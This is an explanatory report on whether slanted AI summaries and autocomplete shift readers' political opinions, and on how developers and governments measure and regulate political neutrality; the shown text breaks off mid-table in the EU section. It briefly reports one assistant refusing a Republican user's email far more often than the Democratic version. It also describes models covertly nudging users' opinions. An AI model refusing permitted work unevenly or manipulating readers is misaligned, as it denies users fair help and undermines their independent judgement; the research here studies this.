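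Each person read one of four versions, chosen at random. The first came from Wikipedia. For the second, the default version, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a "historian and teacher" and gave it no political instruction. For the other two, they first gave the model a set of liberal or conservative opinions based on survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, people answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events:

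| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although their prompt didn't ask for a slant. GPT-4o also tended to use a liberal framing in summaries of similar events that weren't shown to readers, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and their default slant may be weaker, stronger or in another direction.

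### What an effect of 0.14 means

Suppose that opinions follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and that some cutoff divides Wikipedia's readers evenly, with half of them on the liberal side. If another group's average is d standard deviations higher, the share of that group on the liberal side is Φ(d), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d:

> Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

The default summaries would therefore turn a 50/50 split into 56/44, the liberal summaries into 61/39, and the conservative summaries into 45/55.

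A six-point shift would decide a close referendum, but only if every voter had just read the summary. The shift is also smaller for views that few people hold. If 10% of Wikipedia's readers were past some more extreme cutoff, about 13% of the default summary's readers would be. The effect is hard to see in individuals. In a random pair with one reader of each version, the reader of the default summary will be the more liberal about 54% of the time.

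The shift of 0.10 on the original scale equals the effect of one reader in ten moving a whole step while the others didn't move. Shu and colleagues describe it as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This makes the shift sound larger than it is, because the two averages are close together but fall on either side of 3.5, halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal".

The estimate is also imprecise. With about 478 readers per version, the data are compatible with any effect between roughly 0.01 and 0.27. If the true effect is 0.14, an experiment of this size had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. When the chance of detection is this low, statistically significant results tend to be overestimates. Here, a slightly smaller observed difference would not have been statistically significant.

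### An average effect without an effect in any group

The liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts, about 0.21 points for liberals, 0.18 for moderates and 0.19 for conservatives. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, moving them by 0.17 points. The default summaries had a significant effect on readers as a whole, but not on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately.

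Sample size could explain this. If each ideological group made up a third of the sample, only about 160 people in each group read each version. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 points, but not one of 0.1. If so, the default summaries moved all three groups slightly, and the researchers could detect the shift only by pooling them.

A further analysis by Shu and colleagues casts some doubt on this explanation. They used Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, and found moderate support for no effect of the default summaries in each of the three groups. If the summaries affected none of the groups, they can't have affected the average either. The overall difference might be partly due to chance, for instance if the people who got the default version were already slightly more liberal. But Bayesian results depend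 on how large an effect the analyst expects in advance, so these don't rule out a small one. The evidence that a deliberately liberal summary influences readers is considerably stronger than the evidence that the default one does.

The conservative summaries had a weak effect on liberals, perhaps because liberal readers resisted a text that disagreed with them, though conservatives did not resist the liberal text. Alternatively, the conservative text may have been less persuasive. The researchers suggest that an instruction to write as a conservative may have conflicted with the model's own tendencies. Testing conservative summaries by a human writer on the same kinds of readers would help to separate these explanations.

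### Wikipedia as the comparison

The experiment compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which is not a neutral baseline because its editors also select facts and choose words. All the readers saw some account of the events, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o moved people to the left, Wikipedia moved them to the right, or both.

The results depend considerably on which point is treated as neutral. The halfway point between the averages for the liberal and conservative summaries is about 3.52. Readers of the default summaries were 0.05 points to the liberal side of it, and Wikipedia's readers were 0.05 points to the conservative side. There is no better reason to treat the halfway point as neutral than to treat Wikipedia that way, but using it shows that the same data could support a headline about either source.

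The gap between the liberal and conservative summaries doesn't depend on Wikipedia. It was 0.31 points (d of about 0.4), which would turn a 50/50 split into roughly 66/34. This figure is more useful for anyone worried about deliberate influence, because it estimates how far apart two groups of readers could end up if an operator gave the same model opposite instructions.

The four versions may also have contained different facts, even if all were accurate. One account of the Seattle strike might focus on the workers' wages, and another on the city's fear of revolution. The experiment measures the effect of whole summaries, including their labels, causes, omissions and tone, so the 0.14 can't be attributed to word choice alone.

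### One-sided summaries on a balanced search page

Many people see AI summaries at the top of a page of search results, where other information is also available. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a summary still influences readers in that setting. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page for a question such as "what should I know about raw milk?" The other topics were water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food.

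Every page had the same kind of mixture, with four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. A control group saw only these. The other participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to highlight either the benefits or the harms. It appeared either at the top of the page or in the middle. Afterwards people rated how good or bad the product or practice was, how likely they were to use it, and how far they supported a related policy. The table gives Cohen's d compared with the control group:

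| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

An effect of 0.25 would turn a 50/50 split into 60/40. The gap between people who read opposite summaries was about twice as large, at 0.77 points on a six-point scale.

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues conclude that AI summaries influenced all three outcomes, but the effects on intentions and policy are clear only for summaries of harms. After registering their plan, they replaced separate comparisons with a joint test, which can give a significant result even when only one kind of summary, of harms or of benefits, has an effect. The difference between the two kinds could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that harms persuade people more than benefits do.

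The paper describes the policy question as measuring support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, yet scores fell after people read about harms. The researchers presumably reversed the scale, since they report that opinion moved towards the summary's position.

Moving the summary from the middle to the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.10 for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy support. So a summary doesn't have to come first on the page to influence readers, although that probably helps.

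People who said they knew little about the topic were more influenced by summaries of benefits, which fits the pattern in experiments on labels. People who trusted AI more were also more influenced on several measures. But participants reported their familiarity with the topic after seeing the page, so the summary may have affected how well informed they felt. The researchers also didn't vary trust in AI, and people who trust it may differ in other ways.

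This experiment tests emphasis more than vocabulary. The raw milk summary about benefits discussed probiotic bacteria, childhood allergies, the immune system and nutrients, while the one about harms discussed dangerous germs, kidney failure, paralysis and bird flu. The summaries therefore differed in the facts they presented, not only in their wording. But all the participants could read both sides in the search results, so the summary mostly changed which facts were salient, in Entman's sense, rather than which were available.

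The slant was also much stronger than in most real summaries. An ordinary assistant asked about raw milk, for example, would probably mention the germs. Some of the material was also factually wrong, as the researchers told participants at the end. The effect of 0.25 is therefore better evidence of how an operator's deliberately one-sided summaries influence readers than of what happens when a model writes "surged" instead of "rose".

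### Do readers notice the slant?

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that readers can tell when a summary is slanted, which they would need to do to discount it. The University of Delaware team took one real news article, in which local emergency managers said they were no longer counting on help from FEMA, the American disaster agency. Language models rewrote it in four ways, combining a neutral or an emotionally extreme tone with balanced or one-sided coverage. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

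Readers rated how biased the article was, how trustworthy it was, and how far its arguments favoured one side, each on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | Imbalance of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

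The most surprising ratings are in the last column, where readers rated articles that omitted opposing views as hardly more one-sided than articles that included them. When the tone was extreme, they rated the balanced version as slightly more one-sided. None of the differences in this column was significant. Tone seemed to affect ratings of bias more than missing viewpoints did, but the largest difference, between the two balanced versions, fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

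One explanation is that readers can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never seen it. Someone who reads only Summary A of the town's thefts can't know that the article mentioned a youth programme. Another is that the participants, who came from a paid online platform, weren't paying much attention. They rated the same articles as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy, and the researchers had to discard 115 of the 225 sets of written answers, some because people had evidently pasted in text from a chatbot. Also, with groups of 45, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, four times the effect of the default summaries at Yale.

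The extreme tone affected readers' emotions. On a five-point scale, average disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to 3.36 for both extreme versions, and anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the extreme one-sided version. The study didn't measure opinions on disaster policy, so it can't show whether disgusted or anxious readers changed theirs.

After the first ratings, the researchers told participants that a language model had altered the article, showed them the original and asked them to rate the altered article again. According to the paper's abstract, this disclosure modestly improved trustworthiness, but in the results average trust fell by about a quarter of a point. The design can't separate the effect of learning about the AI from that of seeing what it had changed.

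Khatiwada and colleagues also asked participants whether they would be comfortable relying on summaries that keep the facts but soften distressing language, as browser assistants often do with news. While 29.3% were comfortable without conditions, 33.8% wanted a clear label, 24.9% wanted human oversight, and 8.9% said they would not be comfortable. Readers seem fairly willing to accept changes in tone, so it is more important to know whether such changes affect their judgement.

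### Shopping from a summary

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and headlamps or AI summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. The university reports this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

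The average effect of AI summaries on sales could be much smaller than this, because Alessa and colleagues deliberately chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the review's framing, for instance from negative to positive. In the earlier version of their study, models turned negative product reviews into positive summaries in only 1.4% to 2.2% of all cases. If 2% of summaries raised intentions to buy by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average increase would be about 0.6 points.

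A positive summary of a negative review is also closer to an error than to a choice of words, because it gives the shopper a false idea of what the reviewer thought. The experiment shows how much a bad summary can matter when the reader relies on it completely, but it is weak evidence about how readers respond to two accurate summaries with different connotations. The effect also may not carry over to politics, because most people care less about their opinion of an unfamiliar headlamp than about their views on immigration.

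### Writing with a biased assistant

Someone who asks an assistant to summarize a dispute may then use the assistant to write about it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments on writing with AI help, which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. In them, 2,582 people wrote short essays in a program that could suggest how to continue.

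In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some worked without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which had instructions to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. Their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

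A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. This was the closest condition in the study to reading a summary, and it shifted opinions less than the live suggestions did. Writing with the assistant therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of reading its arguments. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall, but the study wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart. Because people usually read summaries without writing anything, the larger shift from live suggestions shouldn't be read as an estimate for summaries.

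In the second experiment, 1,097 people reported their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that favoured one side. Their opinions moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's position, while the control group's didn't. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier account of the two experiments, reports that the opinions expressed in the essays also moved towards the AI's position.

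The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

This suggests that a line of small print under each summary may not solve the problem. In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, about a fifth of the participants were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary, so many people might not notice the small print. Readers also can't tell from a general warning what to correct. If they learn that a summary of the town's thefts may be biased, they still don't know that the youth programme is missing. A warning might work better if it specified the omission or appeared next to the biased passage. Williams-Ceci suggested testing warnings at the moment people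 see the suggestions.

### Do the effects last and add up?

The Yale and search experiments measured opinions right after people read the summaries, and the autocomplete study also measured only short-term effects. An effect that fades by the next morning would matter much less than one that lasts until an election, unless people read similarly slanted summaries every day.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on fading. Suppose someone reads one slanted summary a week, each adds 0.14 standard deviations, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The total approaches:

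> 0.14 / (1 − r)

If half the effect survives each week, the total levels off at 0.28. If a tenth survives, it levels off at about 0.16, barely more than the effect of a single summary. If nine-tenths survive, it reaches 1.4, which would turn a 50/50 split into about 92/8. That last result is hard to believe, partly because the tenth summary of a dispute is unlikely to influence someone as much as the first. Djourelova also found only a very small shift across whole counties after the Associated Press ban, which doesn't support the idea that effects accumulate without limit.

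Readers also encounter competing wordings of the same issue. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that competition between frames changes their influence but doesn't eliminate it. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, so a strong argument could beat a weak one they had heard several times. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the earlier one had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first tended to stick with it.

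This suggests that when people read an AI summary could matter as much as its slant. A summary read just before voting might outweigh a more balanced article read a month earlier. People who want a thirty-word summary are also unlikely to think about it for long, so their opinions may change easily and change back just as easily.

In the search experiment, the summary influenced attitudes even though the results page also contained four headlines against its position. Every page had those headlines, so nobody can tell how much larger the effect would have been without them. Khatiwada and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that balanced or competing presentations tend to weaken the effect of a single frame, while sustained one-sided framing can shift attitudes when people have little motivation to argue back.

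Competing wordings help only readers who see more than one of them. A newspaper reader may see another paper's headline in a shop, but someone who always asks the same assistant gets the same vocabulary each time. Asking a second assistant would provide a competing wording only if the two companies' models had different slants.

Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what people do. *Real, but Limited* (2022), a meta-analysis of political framing experiments by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner, found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible ones on behaviour. The search experiment only partly fits this pattern. Summaries of benefits changed attitudes without clearly changing intentions, but summaries of harms changed both. The experiment did not measure behaviour, such as whether participants drank the milk.

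To test properly whether the effects of slanted wording accumulate, researchers would give people many summaries over several weeks, always slanted in one direction for some people and in alternating directions for others. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* offers a possible model for part of this. It examines exposure to similarly biased content on several simulated platforms, all favouring the same candidate in an Australian election. On one platform, an imitation of X, the second of 30 posts in the feed was a company alert that described a candidate spending taxpayers' money on a holiday. That accusation is much stronger than a slanted synonym, but researchers could keep the repeated exposure and replace the accusation with differences in wording.

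### Changing only the words

None of these experiments on AI-written text isolates the effect of word choice. The search summaries contained different facts, some of the product summaries reversed the reviewer's opinion, and the autocomplete suggestions were arguments. The Delaware study comes closest because its instructions for changing the tone kept the underlying facts the same. But its neutral versions used fewer direct quotations than its extreme ones, so they also differed in content. The study measured only readers' impressions of the article.

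A cleaner experiment would vary the words and the facts separately. For the town's thefts, it could use four summaries:

| | Youth programme included | Youth programme omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | "Reported thefts rose from 500 to 560 in a year. The council closed a youth programme the year before. It will vote on hiring ten officers." | "Reported thefts rose from 500 to 560 in a year. The council will vote on hiring ten officers." |
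| Loaded wording | "Reported thefts surged from 500 to 560 in a year. The council closed a youth programme the year before. It will vote on hiring ten officers." | "Reported thefts surged from 500 to 560 in a year. The council will vote on hiring ten officers." |

The two rows differ only in "rose" and "surged", so comparing them would measure the effect of the word. Comparing the columns would measure the effect of leaving out a fact. The design would also show whether "surged" has more influence on readers who know nothing about the youth programme. One word in one dispute could be unusual, so the researchers would need many disputes, with pairs of words taken from real AI summaries. People from both sides should first confirm that the paired texts make the same factual claims.

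The questions should cover beliefs as well as policy, since "surged" might affect beliefs more than policy views, like the metaphorical words that Brugman and colleagues studied. Asking the same people again two weeks later would show how much of the effect remains.

The main obstacle is the number of readers needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, an experiment that asks each person once needs about 16/d² people in each group. For an effect of 0.14, that is roughly 800 per group, which is affordable. For 0.04, the average effect of metaphorical words, it is 10,000. An experiment with 2,000 people could therefore miss a small effect of wording. Having each person read summaries of ten or twenty different disputes would reduce the number needed, but some might guess the purpose.

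The result would help developers decide what to fix first. If "surged" influenced readers about as much as leaving out the youth programme did, a list of words to avoid would be useful. If only the omission mattered, developers would do better to check which facts their summaries leave out.

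## The neutrality rules of developers and governments

Some developers already have rules about political neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six aims for the company's assistant, one of which is to "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible". The others concern opinions, accuracy, balance and respect. For instance, Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and it should be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support.

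Anthropic pursues these aims partly through the system prompt of its own app, Claude.ai. Fortune (2025) reported that the company rewrote that prompt to include the instruction about neutral terms. Anthropic also rewards Claude during training for showing certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could tell whether it is conservative or liberal. But companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these standards. A news site could have Claude write its bullet-point summaries with no instruction about vocabulary, or with an instruction to write "illegal aliens".

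The published aim doesn't specify which terms are neutral. A neutral term is easier to settle on for the estate tax than for immigrants without legal status, and the phrase "where possible" presumably allows for the harder cases.

### Paired prompts

Anthropic measures neutrality with a paired test, in which a model gets two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Some ask for a persuasive essay, some for an evaluation of evidence, and some for a funny story. A Claude model then grades the responses on three measures:

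- **Even-handedness.** Do both requests get help of similar depth, with equally strong evidence? Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives.** Does the response acknowledge the other side, for example with a sentence that begins "however"?
- **Refusals.** Does the model decline to help?

None of these tests measures whether Claude follows the aim about terminology. Suppose a tester asks for one essay in favour of hiring ten police officers in the town and another against. Claude writes two essays of equal length and quality, both of which describe "criminals" who "prey" on residents. The second essay then has to defend the youth programme in words that suit the other side, which may make it a little less persuasive. A very attentive grader might notice, but the pair would more likely pass because the essays match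 in depth, evidence and vocabulary.

Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It points out that comparing only the lengths of two responses would miss a case where one used notably more persuasive language, and that with too many criteria, hardly any model could pass. But its example is a difference between two responses, and a paired test has a harder time detecting a habit of wording that appears in both.

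Anthropic's test might never cover a case like the town's Summaries A and B, because the tasks Anthropic describes do not include summarizing an article, and a request to summarize has no opposing version unless the tester invents one. A tester could write two articles describing the same conduct, one about a Republican mayor and one about a Democratic mayor. Comparing the summaries would show whether Claude called one mayor "principled" and the other "stubborn", but it would not show a preference for "criminals", because that word would appear in both.

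### From 94% to 99%

In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and Grok 4 scored 96%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Newer models have since replaced these, and the published scores for Claude have risen:

| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
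| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The April figures come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which also mentions a review of political conversations with three outside organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives the previous model's score as 94.9%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to more even-handed treatment of requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%. These improvements have little to do with news summaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

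The 99% comes from Anthropic's election update of 14 October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a largely AI-run website. The site found no number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for that result in the Anthropic pages it checked. It ran its own test with 36 pairs and two judges from other companies. Depending on the judge, Haiku 5.5 was even-handed on 34 or 35 pairs and Sonnet 5.5 on 35 or 36. With so few pairs, the true rates could be anywhere from 82% to 100%, so the results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but don't confirm it.

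A score of 99% leaves little room for improvement. If the October run used all 1,350 pairs, only about 14 failed. A developer who wanted to find the remaining slant would need a different test.

### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation that focuses more on language. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each in five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. In the charged questions about the border, for instance, one user complains of "racist border militarization" and another that the country "is being invaded". The model GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on the five axes below. The last column shows what this grader would probably find in Summary A if the user had asked a neutral question.

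| Axis | What counts as bias | Summary A |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting their phrase in scare quotes | nothing |
| User escalation | repeating and amplifying the user's political stance | nothing |
| Personal political expression | presenting a political opinion as the model's own | perhaps "preying" |
| Asymmetric coverage | emphasizing one legitimate perspective or omitting others | the missing youth programme, if the grader knew of it |
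| Political refusals | declining to engage without a valid reason | nothing |

OpenAI's test therefore has a better chance than Anthropic's of catching the summary, because it grades each answer by itself and checks for omissions. OpenAI also recognizes that style can amplify a slant even when every fact is correct. But the grader would need the local article to know that the summary left out the programme, and the test consists of questions without articles. OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, although retrieved pages are one way a partisan label gets into an answer. Summary B might score better than A, because "offending has spread" is less obviously an opinion.

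OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral, but penalizes it for amplifying the user's stance. If a user asks about "these criminals", an answer that repeats "criminals" could therefore be acceptable, while one that adds "preying" could count as escalation. Putting "criminals" in scare quotes could count as invalidation. A plain description such as "people who steal" avoids both problems.

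OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected the answers most. The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. This figure includes answers on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets, so it understates the rate of bias in political answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share of ChatGPT responses were similar, OpenAI's limit would mean about one biased answer in 575 political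 ones. That rate would still be low, but the grader can count only the kinds of bias it can detect.

These results are also more than a year old. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, repeats that ChatGPT should be objective by default and should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people, but it contains no new scores.

### Google, Meta and xAI

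Other developers have published less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' plans in June and found that Google's elections statement did not cover political bias, xAI had no clear elections policy, and Meta's statement had no information about safeguards for its AI models.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model gave answers with a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok did. In Anthropic's test seven months later, Grok 4 scored 96% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Grok had a new version by then, but most of the gap is more likely due to the companies measuring different things, since a model can avoid partisan answers and still give one side much better help.

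xAI publishes some of Grok's instructions. In July 2025 they told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. That is a rule about which claims to make, and Grok could follow it in almost any vocabulary.

### Models grading models

Critics object that developers use their own models as judges. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that most of that model's system card is Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision. A model that grades political wording may share the habits it is supposed to detect. If Claude learned from its training text that "undocumented" is the ordinary term, it probably won't flag the word when another Claude model uses it.

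Anthropic's reply is that other graders gave similar results. In 2025, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But most pairs passed, so two graders would often agree by chance. The six models' average score was 89.5%. If GPT-5 passed the same share, chance alone would produce this much agreement:

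> 0.895² + 0.105² ≈ 0.81

Cohen's kappa is then (0.92 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.57. That is only moderate agreement.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes GPT-5's grades for a sample of 250 prompts. When both answers in a pair were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair and Claude failed it. Claude was the stricter grader in these cases, which is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic chose a lenient one. Two capable models, given the same instructions, also differed on whether an imbalance in persuasiveness should count against a pair, which is close to the question of whether wording matters.

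Using a second model from another company to grade answers reduces the risk of favouritism, but both companies' models could still miss the same bias because they learn from much of the same web text. People from both political parties could check for this by marking the loaded words in a sample of answers.

Bernard also objects to counting refusals as bias. If a model declines to discuss abortion with anyone, it is unhelpful but doesn't favour a side. Unequal refusals, however, do favour a side. In The Stochastic Parrot's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write a Republican's email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. The two Claude models sometimes declined to give one-word answers to political questions, but did so for both sides.

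### Prompts unlike users' own

The prompts in these tests are also simpler than real conversations. Anthropic's evaluation scores one response to one short request, while a user may talk to an assistant for an hour and paste in three articles. It also weights all topics equally, although people ask about some far more than others.

In the usage sample Anthropic published in October 2026, only about 0.01% of American conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of conversations touched on politics on Election Day, and that most people with election questions wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. Answering these questions involves condensing facts about a dispute, much as a summary does, so a test built largely around requests to argue or persuade provides little evidence about the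 words Claude chooses in such answers. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they may also know less and so be easier to influence.

OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by mixing typical questions with deliberately provocative ones and by applying its grader to real traffic. Anthropic now reports results both with and without its system prompt, which is useful because other companies' products may not include it. Neither change tests how a model summarizes an article it is given.

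### Slant as users perceive it

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had users instead of a model judge political slant for *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). About 10,000 Americans made about 180,000 assessments of how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 questions.

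Members of both parties agreed, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion of technology companies. The researchers also chose mostly questions about values, which facts alone can't settle, so people were probably not just mistaking an unwelcome fact for slant.

The researchers then prompted the models to be neutral. The new answers were more ambivalent, people saw them as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This is encouraging for developers because an instruction is much cheaper than retraining. But an ambivalent answer differs in its arguments as well as its words, so the study doesn't show that neutral vocabulary alone would have had the same effects.

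Users' ratings could catch some things that a paired test misses. If a model always wrote about criminals "preying" on towns, many readers would notice the tone without seeing a second answer. The Delaware experiment by Khatiwada and colleagues suggests that they would be less likely to notice that Summary A omits the youth programme. The ratings are also from 2025, so they are weak evidence of which current models seem slanted. Whether users' approval is the right standard is a separate question.

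### Neutrality in American procurement

In the United States, Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). The first, truth-seeking, includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" (quoted in MeriTalk).

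Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* notes an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. Whether a word choice breaks the rule therefore depends largely on intent. A company that secretly instructed its model to write "criminals" would probably break it. If the model picked up the word from crime news, the ban would be hard to apply because nobody intended the judgment, but an official could still argue that the model was not a "neutral" tool.

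The exception may also permit more than it seems to. A developer that publishes its system prompt could argue that its instructions about labels are readily accessible to users. Agency staff could also request a summary in their department's preferred terms and pass it on to the public, who would not have seen the request.

The order does not define neutral wording, and its own wording is far from neutral. Its title is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and the concepts it criticizes include "transgenderism" and "systemic racism." Many transgender people reject "transgenderism" because it makes being transgender sound like a doctrine. "Systemic racism" is a structural explanation for inequality. A model that named it as a cause could look ideological to an official applying the order, while one that always omitted it would look slanted to people who accept it.

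The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, turned the order into purchasing guidance in December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and Government Executive (2025) reports that they also had to review existing contracts. Vendors must measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that the guidance advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. Agencies can check vocabulary without the weights by collecting answers and counting words. But a vendor could more easily offer a score like Anthropic's 99%, which would not show whether its model habitually uses a particular label.

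OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence from its requirements, but it tells agencies to check how well such models fit the principles before using them.

Federal agencies were still adopting the rules in late 2026. The Department of Energy had sent its contracting officers the guidance in May, in its *Acquisition Letter* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for many agencies, drafted its own contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA revised some of the wording and issued the clause around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking.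 The clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Later that month, the Pentagon issued guidance on the two principles to its purchasing officials (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

All these rules concern what the government buys. They don't require consumer chatbots to use neutral terms, though a company that sells to both the government and consumers may find it simpler to train one model.

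### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act has no general rule on political neutrality, but Article 5(1)(a) bans certain kinds of manipulation. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several further conditions hold. The table applies them to two cases, an assistant whose wording leans one way by accident and an operator that secretly orders slanted summaries before a referendum:

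| Condition | Accidental lean | Secret instruction |
|---|---|---|
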